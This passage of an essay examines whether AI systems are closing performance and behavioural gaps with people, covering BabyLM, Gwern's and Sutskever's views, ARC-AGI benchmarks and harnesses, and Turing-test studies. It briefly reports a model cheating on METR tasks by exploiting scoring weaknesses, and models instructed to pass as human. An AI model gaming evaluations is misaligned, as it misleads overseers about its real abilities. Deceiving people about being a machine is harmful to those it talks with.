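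Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training language models on talk with children instead of adult text. In one study, GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, whether they had learned from 4.3 million words of such talk or from the same amount of Wikipedia. This suggests that models' slow learning has more to do with the learning procedure than with the choice of text, at least for common grammar.

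The limits on data are also less strict than they look. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words trains on a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of an earlier round argued that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify treating this as equivalent to repeated passes. On the other hand, the models have no parents to point at things or answer questions.

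Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. GPT-BERT's score of 86% supports the first part of this conclusion. It is only about four points below the average adult's, so learning common grammar doesn't require trillions of words.

With so little data, a model's inductive biases largely determine what it learns, as *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out. These biases come from the network's design, its starting parameters and the update rule. Gradient descent doesn't change any of these, so people competing in BabyLM improve them by trial and error.

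### Gwern's second thoughts

Gwern's 2020 essay made one of the best-known cases for scaling. He still thinks it was broadly right, but in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he began in 2024, he lists observations that it doesn't explain:

- Models need vastly more text than people, yet they seem to learn about as efficiently in narrow comparisons on small amounts of data.
- GPT-3 had about 0.1 trillion parameters. Very loose estimates give the human brain the equivalent of 100 trillion, each of which may be worth thousands of a network's parameters. Yet Gwern doesn't feel that GPT-3 knows less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does. He finds a thousandth more plausible, but then the brain would seem to use its parameters very wastefully.
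- Large models can memorise pages of text after one reading. People forget almost their entire early childhood.
- Children develop in spurts, with periods of strange mistakes, while a network's loss usually falls smoothly.

Gwern also cites the persistence of adversarial examples and the fact that small models predict the next token better than humans do. To him, savants such as Kim Peek look like the human version of a language model. Peek reportedly memorised books as a toddler but couldn't explain many common proverbs as an adult.

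His explanation is that too much memorising gets in the way of abstraction. Ordinary training quickly finds a nearby setting of the parameters that fits the data with a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts. Another setting might fit the data equally well using more general rules, but it may be far away, and the loss does little to move the parameters towards it.

The main evidence that a network can make such a move is "grokking", which researchers have seen in small networks trained on arithmetic. At first, the network gets every training problem right and almost every new problem wrong. Much later in training, it sometimes starts to get the new problems right too.

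Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, makes this more likely. Once the network has memorised the answers, its loss is almost zero, so the gradient barely changes the parameters, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Memorisation tends to need large parameters, so training gradually replaces it with a general method that produces the same answers with smaller ones.

Gwern proposes trying for the same effect in a language model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps 100 trillion. It would learn from only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall, so that large steps "catapult" the network out of its current solution and small steps let it settle into a new one. He predicts that it would forget most of what it read and do badly on tests for much of its training, but eventually generalise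 as people do.

The scaling formula gives a very different forecast. One hundred million words are about 130 million tokens. In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, the data term for that many tokens is about 2.2 regardless of model size, which is 14 times Chinchilla's entire estimated gap. The formula describes ordinary training on much larger collections of text, so it doesn't rule out Gwern's idea, but his method would have to do much better than the formula predicts.

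He suggests starting with an arithmetic test that needs few resources. Researchers would take the hardest 0.1% of problems and check whether the new training method makes errors on them fall faster with scale. An average over all problems could hide the benefit, because a model can get most of them right with memorised answers and approximations.

Gwern rates his own confidence in the proposal as "unlikely". Goedecke thinks the idea is worth trying but mentions two pieces of evidence against it. Neither four years of BabyLM nor an experiment that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data has produced a sudden leap in generalisation. Gwern could answer that these models were far too small, which would make the full proposal expensive to refute. Goedecke quotes an AI model's estimate of $3–10 billion for the run, which would appear to be failing until generalisation suddenly improved.

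Gwern's remedy would change the size of the network, the data and the size of the steps, but it would still use gradient descent. He therefore objects to how developers use gradient descent, and questions whether lowering the loss in the usual way will lead to human-like generalisation.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up SSI, similarly told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

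He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks developers produce models like the first student partly because they design training tasks with benchmarks in mind.

People may need few examples because evolution has already done much of the learning. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours already sees very well. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them from relatively few examples. He infers that people have a better way of learning than machines do.

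Sutskever suspects that part of it is a good value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A value function could give feedback much earlier, but he thinks it would make training faster without fixing the deeper problem of generalisation.

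Sutskever says people's abilities prove that better learning is possible, but this doesn't mean gradient descent can achieve it. He declined to describe the principle he has in mind. He has a commercial interest in the view that scaling is no longer enough, since his company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach.

### An employee who never improves

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that the main thing models lack is continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. He spent over a hundred hours trying to use them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they became very good by noticing what he and his audience liked.

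He compares the way users teach a model to saxophone lessons in which each student gets only one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. In a December 2025 essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that developers were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job.

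Long contexts partly solve this problem. Patel found that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote its first few paragraphs, but the improvement was gone by the next session. A tool can save notes between sessions, but the notes may leave out what matters. The programming assistant Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had made with Patel because its summary of the session didn't include the reason for the change.

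Developers could instead keep training the model. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that developers might add training runs every week, and later every day, using data from the model's work. The same person gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028.

Developers already train existing models further in this general way, for example on long documents, as in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*. But such training adds a general skill from a large body of text, whereas Patel's editors learned from one employer's comments.

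Gwern discusses dynamic evaluation, a method closer to what Patel wants. The model takes gradient descent steps on the text it is currently working with, using the next words as the target. It needs no marked answers, so it can learn even from a list of unanswered questions. This can raise a small model's performance to that of a much larger one. Engineers therefore choose to keep parameters fixed for convenience, though Gwern says hardly anyone uses the alternative.

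The harder problem is learning enough from each correction. Suppose a user tells a model only whether each draft is acceptable, and about half are. Just measuring that rate to within about one percentage point takes around 2,500 verdicts, or about a year of working days at ten a day. A human editor who hears "this clip needs more context" may avoid the mistake from then on. A model can also use that sentence well while it remains in the context window, but engineers need a way to make the lesson last without thousands of repetitions.

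In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers this a difference of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he expects both to improve. Rothschild (2026) similarly argues in *The New Associationism* that gradual error correction underlies most modern AI and may be a useful provisional model of human learning.

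Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that developers will soon use 10²⁷ to train one model. If they could match the efficiency of human learning, they would have over 3,000 times the computation they needed. This suggests that computing power isn't the main obstacle to matching human learning.

Developers may not need models to learn as efficiently as people do to close most performance gaps. Greenblatt points out that a company can train a model once, with far more data than any person sees, and then run as many copies as it likes. Each new human employee has to learn the job individually. This advantage is smaller when the knowledge is specific to one workplace. There may be only a few hundred examples of what Patel wants from an editor, and nobody else needs a model trained on them.

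## What benchmark progress shows

Most of the evidence that machines are catching up with people comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. To measure a performance gap, researchers also need a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Many benchmarks have no human baseline, or one based on a handful of people.

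ImageNet, the photograph-labelling competition that made deep learning famous, is an early example. Systems had five guesses at each picture's label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports that one researcher labelled 1,500 pictures and got about 5% wrong, a figure machines beat in 2015. A second person, who practised less, got 12% wrong, so machines would have matched human performance sooner if that person had been the baseline.

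The other benchmarks in the table are newer. The three ARC-AGI benchmarks come from Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop. Their latest scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its latest score is OpenAI's figure for its model GPT-6 Astra.

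| Benchmark | Launch | Human baseline and who set it | Best score near launch | Latest top score | Time to parity or saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition | 2010 | 95%, one researcher | 72% | 98% (2017, its last year) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97% and 98%, two people, reported by ARC Prize | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% | Over 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Every task solvable by people, tested by ARC Prize on over 400 | About 3% | 95.8% | Under 16 months to pass 90% |
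| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | None comparable | About 5% | 98% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Median number of moves among people who finished each level, set by ARC Prize | 0.50% | 100.00% | 5 months |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch launched Tier 4 with 50 problems and reissued it with 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Nearly everyone would score zero on Tier 4, so it can't show whether machines have caught up with ordinary people. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar drawback, because it asks specialist questions from dozens of academic fields and nobody is a specialist in all of them.

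The ARC series is more useful here because its designers look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard.

### Coloured grids

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to measure how well a system learns from a few examples, not how much it already knows. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects fall, or that everything disappears except the largest shape. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds per task on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores of the two people who make up the human baseline.

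The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. For years, making language models larger hardly helped. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. Much of that rise came from test-time training, in which the program takes gradient descent steps on a new task's examples before it answers. Test-time training resembles the dynamic evaluation that Gwern recommends. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made further progress by reasoning at length before answering.

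ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in one task, and people's average time rose to about 300 seconds. The best system that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested for *ARC-AGI-2* scored around 3%. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system that repeatedly revised its own answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, reports a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

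Much of this progress could have come from practice on similar tasks. ARC tasks are easy to check, so a developer can have a model generate new ones, solve them, discard the wrong solutions and train on the rest, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have had training of this kind, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of bare numbers and no mention of ARC, referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns to them. The survey also suggests that the gains may come mostly from huge numbers of artificial tasks. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the companies don't publish their training data.

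Small, specialised programs can get far through practice alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data in about four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network, which solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Cognizant's network can do nothing except ARC puzzles, though a few years ago its ARC-AGI-1 score would have looked like a sign of general intelligence.

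Optimists can accept that developers may have trained on millions of similar puzzles, because the optimists' method is to measure a gap and then train on the measure, and it worked here. But such training leaves open whether the gap also closed on tasks that developers didn't train for.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another. An in-house studio made the games, and automated tests checked that random play would hardly ever finish a level beyond the first.

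The designers also tried to make practice less useful. Only 25 of the games are public. Of the private games, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a, the level's score is

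(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4% and an unfinished one earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a player who can't finish the last level can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

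When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. With five levels per game, a player would get that score by finishing only the first level of about four of the 55 games at human speed. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% at the start of September. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%.

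Chollet said at the test's launch that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was wrong to expect machines to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

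### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra also scored much lower on the same games with a different harness, the software that shows a model each screen, passes its moves to the game and determines what it can remember. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing a model's memory.

Leading models reason privately before each move. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, so the rest of its reasoning is lost before the next move. With the Provider Adapter, the private reasoning carries over between moves. When the record gets too long, the software compresses it into a summary, a step called compaction.

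OpenAI had already complained about this in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Besides discarding the model's reasoning, the official harness at the time deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, each taking at least one character, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. GPT-5.6 Sol kept working out the same game from scratch. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

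Memory mattered more than thinking time for Astra. With the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, it scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

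Which harness is fairer depends on the question. The Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human tests, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness treats all models alike, and ARC Prize believes a true AGI should be able to cope with it. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark. In an early test of such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and zero on another.

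Astra's two results used the same model parameters, so gradient descent can't explain the 37-point difference between them. Engineers closed that part of the gap by changing the software around the model. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30%, but ARC Prize hasn't confirmed the claim. However, OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions unlike their training. This distribution shift may partly explain Astra's lower score.

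### People don't score 100%

ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3 with the claim that humans score 100%. This means that at least two of the people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. The success rate varied from game to game, with all ten players winning one game and two out of fourteen winning another.

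A panel's results will look far better than those of its individual members. If each person had a 42% chance of finishing each game, a group of ten would include at least two winners in 96% of games. The designers could then revise or drop the other 4%, and every remaining game would count as "solvable by humans".

The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A commenter on an AI forum, momom2, accuses the foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee a high human score and punish anything below it. At launch the baseline was even stricter because it used the second-best player. The foundation later switched to the median because a lucky early choice could distort the result, and said this raised scores by only about half a point.

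OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the estimate fits the completion rate. If it's roughly right, Astra had probably overtaken the average tester even with the Standard harness, since it scored 62.7% on the harder private games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below that average, scoring 38.3% on the public games.

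Machines are still more expensive than people at these games. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished. They finished 42% of their attempts, so each finished game cost about $35.

### Running out of easy tasks

Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026) at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize likewise holds that the field can declare AGI when the foundation runs out of gaps to test. No result on a single benchmark can show that this criterion has been met. ARC Prize had said in advance that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

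One new task of the right kind is enough to show that a system falls short, but failing to find one proves little, because the designers may have run out of ideas while the system still has weaknesses. The criterion is also broader than the ARC series. Taken literally, it covers physical chores such as tidying a kitchen, as well as the altered pictures and unusual Go positions that researchers find by searching for a particular program's weaknesses. But it concerns only the performance gap, not the behavioural gap.

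By March 2026, the foundation had begun work on a fourth benchmark and planned a fifth, with a release each year if progress warranted it. In its September analysis of Astra, the foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Neither benchmark had appeared in the foundation's results by 20 November.

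These plans would depart from the earlier benchmarks. An ordinary person can finish a small puzzle game in a few minutes, but few people could improve an AI system, and it's much harder to agree on a score for inventing something than for finishing a level. If the fourth benchmark isn't easy for ordinary people, a low score on it won't reveal the kind of gap that the first three did. The change may be a sign that such gaps are getting harder to find in this kind of format. None of the three existing benchmarks is now a test that ordinary people pass and the best systems fail, at least when developers can use their own memory tools.

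### From a score to a closed gap

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train on, according to Wei's verifier's law. Even the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and the ARC Prize Foundation warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Rising scores therefore probably overstate progress on jobs where success is a matter of judgement.

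Benchmarks can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in published software, and a system passes an item if its fix satisfies hidden checks. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 items that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark. If those checks rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

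OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the published fix can pass even a faulty check, so a score above 84% might reflect memorization more than skill. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty checks lower them, so the total score doesn't show how large either effect is. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark and in 2026 also audited the harder SWE-bench Pro.

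Another difficulty is deciding how reliable a system must be to count as able to do a task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. In May 2026, METR put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

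A 50% success rate is useful when mistakes are easy to spot, but no employer would accept it from an accountant. Suppose a model succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, which is odds of 1 to 1, and each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be a quarter as long, or 4 hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the task has to be 99 times shorter, or about ten minutes. The real curve differs between models, and people fail at long tasks too, but whether a model can do two days' work depends heavily on the success rate required.

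METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. If horizons double about every four months, as recent estimates suggest, the gap between the two figures represents about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed the task honestly if cheating hadn't been easier. Goodhart's law thus applies to measuring models as well as to training them.

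Tests on complete jobs avoid some of these problems. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as design and video, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while models of that period already did very well on many question-and-answer tests, so results on the two kinds of test can differ widely at the same time. The models with the latest scores in the table are all newer, so the 2.5% figure doesn't measure what they can do.

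More recent results are mixed. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, has eight tasks from real AI development and a baseline from 24 experts, at least two for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). But the tasks cover designing experiments and interpreting the results, not choosing which problem to work on. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat in the same year that its ARC-AGI-3 scores went from almost nothing to almost perfect.

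### Closing the gap or moving it

Optimists can cite the last column of the table. Machines took over six years to match people on ARC-AGI-1, less than 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and about five months to saturate ARC-AGI-3. If every new test takes machines less time than the one before, people seem to be running out of tests that machines fail.

Sceptics can point to the launch scores. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, but every leading model tested on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched scored below 1%. The gap had closed only in the format that developers had been working on, and it reappeared when the format changed.

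Neither column is good evidence by itself. Part of the acceleration comes from developers paying more attention to ARC. The 2020 competition offered $20,000, and ARC was fairly obscure until 2024. By the end of 2025, the four leading American developers were all quoting ARC scores when they released a model. A benchmark will be beaten sooner if the richest companies are trying to beat it, even if their systems learn no faster.

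Launch scores are low partly because nobody launches a benchmark that machines have already solved. Suppose the best system fails on 30% of the kinds of task that people find easy. A designer who tries ten ideas will find about three that the system fails. If the system improves until it fails on only 3%, a designer who tries a hundred ideas will still find about three. Both designers can publish a benchmark with a launch score near zero, even though the improved system has closed nine tenths of the original gap.

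We would therefore learn more from the number of ideas that designers had to try than from the launch score. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, but it dropped games that people found too hard, so this ratio doesn't show how rare it was for machines to fail a game. A designer could settle the matter by choosing tasks only because people find them easy, without checking them against any model, and then publishing machines' scores on all of them. Machines should fail a smaller share of each new batch if the gap is closing, and about the same share if only the measured part of it is.

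ARC Prize's results already contain a rough version of this comparison, since many models have scores on all three benchmarks:

- Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, has 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 96.5%, 83.9% and 72.4%.

Two models that score about the same on the grid puzzles are 70 points apart on the games. Whatever raised Inkling's scores on the puzzles didn't carry over to the games, as sceptics would predict. But the list doesn't include the harness each model used, and Astra's two results differ by 37 points, so the harness could account for a large part of the 70-point gap.

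Sonnet's result supports the optimists' view, provided Anthropic didn't train it on many similar games. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so a model can't do well by memorising the public set. But a developer with enough computing power could generate thousands of unfamiliar games and train on those, as the foundation suspects developers did with the grids. Researchers would need to know what was in the training data, or test a task that no developer had trained for, to distinguish general learning from practice.

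Researchers could test this at the next benchmark launch by running today's models, unchanged and with the same harness, on the first day. The benchmark would need tasks that ordinary people can do and designers who hadn't studied those models' mistakes. Scores well above those that earlier models got at earlier launches would mean that training had closed part of the gap before anyone measured it. If scores start near zero and rise only in models trained afterwards, the sceptics' account fits better.

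## Whether higher-scoring systems behave more like people

Benchmark scores measure the performance gap. If the behavioural gap shrank along with it, training a system only for high scores would also make its behaviour human-like, and engineers wouldn't need records of human choices like those used to train Centaur. The relevant evidence comes from studies that measured how human-like a system's behaviour was when it hadn't been trained to behave like a person.

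### Two conversations at once

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used the version of the test that Turing described in 1950. An interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. A machine that behaved exactly like people would be picked half the time.

The 284 participants were undergraduates and people recruited online. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as witness. The median conversation had eight messages. The machine was either a language model or ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could catch a weak imitator.

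The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. They also gave some models a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

| Machine | Wins against undergraduates | Wins against online participants | All wins |
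|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Greater ability doesn't make a model act like a person by default. Without a persona prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better in the Turing test than ELIZA, which would score close to zero on any modern benchmark. Adding the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its parameters.

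Higher-scoring models do seem better at acting like a person when asked to. In Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators talked to one witness at a time. They judged GPT-4 with the best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for real people. A year later, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

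Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, which is a sign that it did not behave exactly like people. If it had, they could only have guessed. They could tell the two witnesses apart most of the time, but mistook the model for the human. An interrogator who noticed this could have reversed their judgements and been right 73% of the time.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that no machine should beat people at this test, and that if one does, the experiment went wrong. Interrogators may instead have a mistaken idea of how strangers write, which the persona fitted better than real strangers did. LLaMa's 56% is closer to 50%, but it averages two groups that leaned in opposite directions. The undergraduates' 45% could be chance, however.

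Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few who typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for overriding a chatbot's instructions were right most often. Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they based their verdict on something a witness didn't know. A model that can answer almost any question has to appear ignorant of some things to pass as human, but doing so on a benchmark would lower its score.

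### Longer and stricter tests

Five minutes isn't long, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. They tested GPT-5 and LLaMa because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. They report that, across all their experiments, three current systems won at least half the time. GPT-4o and ELIZA fell far short of that, so the third must be GPT-5.

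In other studies, people have identified machines much more often. Rahimov and colleagues describe one with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, and another with sessions of about seven minutes, in which they identified GPT-4 in nine cases out of ten. Both studies used older models than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not explain the higher rates.

In their own experiment, Rahimov and colleagues tested the same models under two sets of rules. In the simple version, the tester chatted with one partner for two minutes, received 50 cents whatever the verdict, and was always talking to a machine. In the stricter version, the tester had five minutes and talked to a person and a machine side by side. The person tried to help the tester, and both earned another 50 cents for a correct verdict. A short quiz beforehand removed people who hadn't read the instructions.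 A model that passed the simple version failed the stricter one. Several conditions changed at once, so it's unclear which mattered most.

They also criticise Jones and Bergen for having participants switch roles, which may confuse them, and for not paying extra for correct answers. Only about three quarters of Jones and Bergen's interrogators recognised ELIZA, so some probably weren't trying very hard.

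In 1950, Turing predicted that within about fifty years, average interrogators would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* adds that in 1952 he expected success in his unrestricted test to take at least 100 years. Jones and Bergen's results meet his 1950 standard, about 25 years late, but are much weaker evidence about how machines would do in a long interrogation by experts.

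Within a given experiment, longer conversations have done little to help people tell machines from humans. Jones and Bergen found no significant effect of length overall in their five-minute games, though extra time did seem to help against LLaMa. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to distinguish human group discussions from artificial ones, also found no significant effect of length. Extra conversation can't make an ideal judge less accurate, since the judge can ignore it, so these results may reflect the limits of human judges more than the machines' similarity to people.

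### How many observations a judge needs

How much could an ideal judge learn from a conversation? The total variation distance gives the answer for a single observation. If P and Q are the human and machine distributions over possible behaviours y, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no behaviour in common. If a judge sees one behaviour that is equally likely to come from a person or a machine, the best possible judge identifies the source correctly with probability ½ + ½ TV. In the earlier 70/50 example, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, which gives the judge's 60% success rate.

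Now suppose that people have some habit 50% of the time and a machine has it 52% of the time. The distance is 0.02, so one observation lets the judge be right only 51% of the time. With n independent observations, the judge can count how often the habit appears and answer "machine" if the share is above 51%. Chance makes this share vary around its true value with a standard error of about

√(0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.5/√n.

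In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the average and another 5% lie more than 1.645 below it. To mistake people for machines 5% of the time and machines for people 5% of the time, the judge therefore needs the cut-off to be 1.645 standard errors from both 50% and 52%:

1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.01

√n = 82.25

n ≈ 6,800.

The same calculation for other differences gives:

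| Rate in people and machine | Best accuracy after one observation | Observations for 5% error each way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 60% | About 60 |
| 50% and 60% | 55% | About 270 |
| 50% and 52% | 51% | About 6,800 |
| 50% and 51% | 50.5% | About 27,000 |

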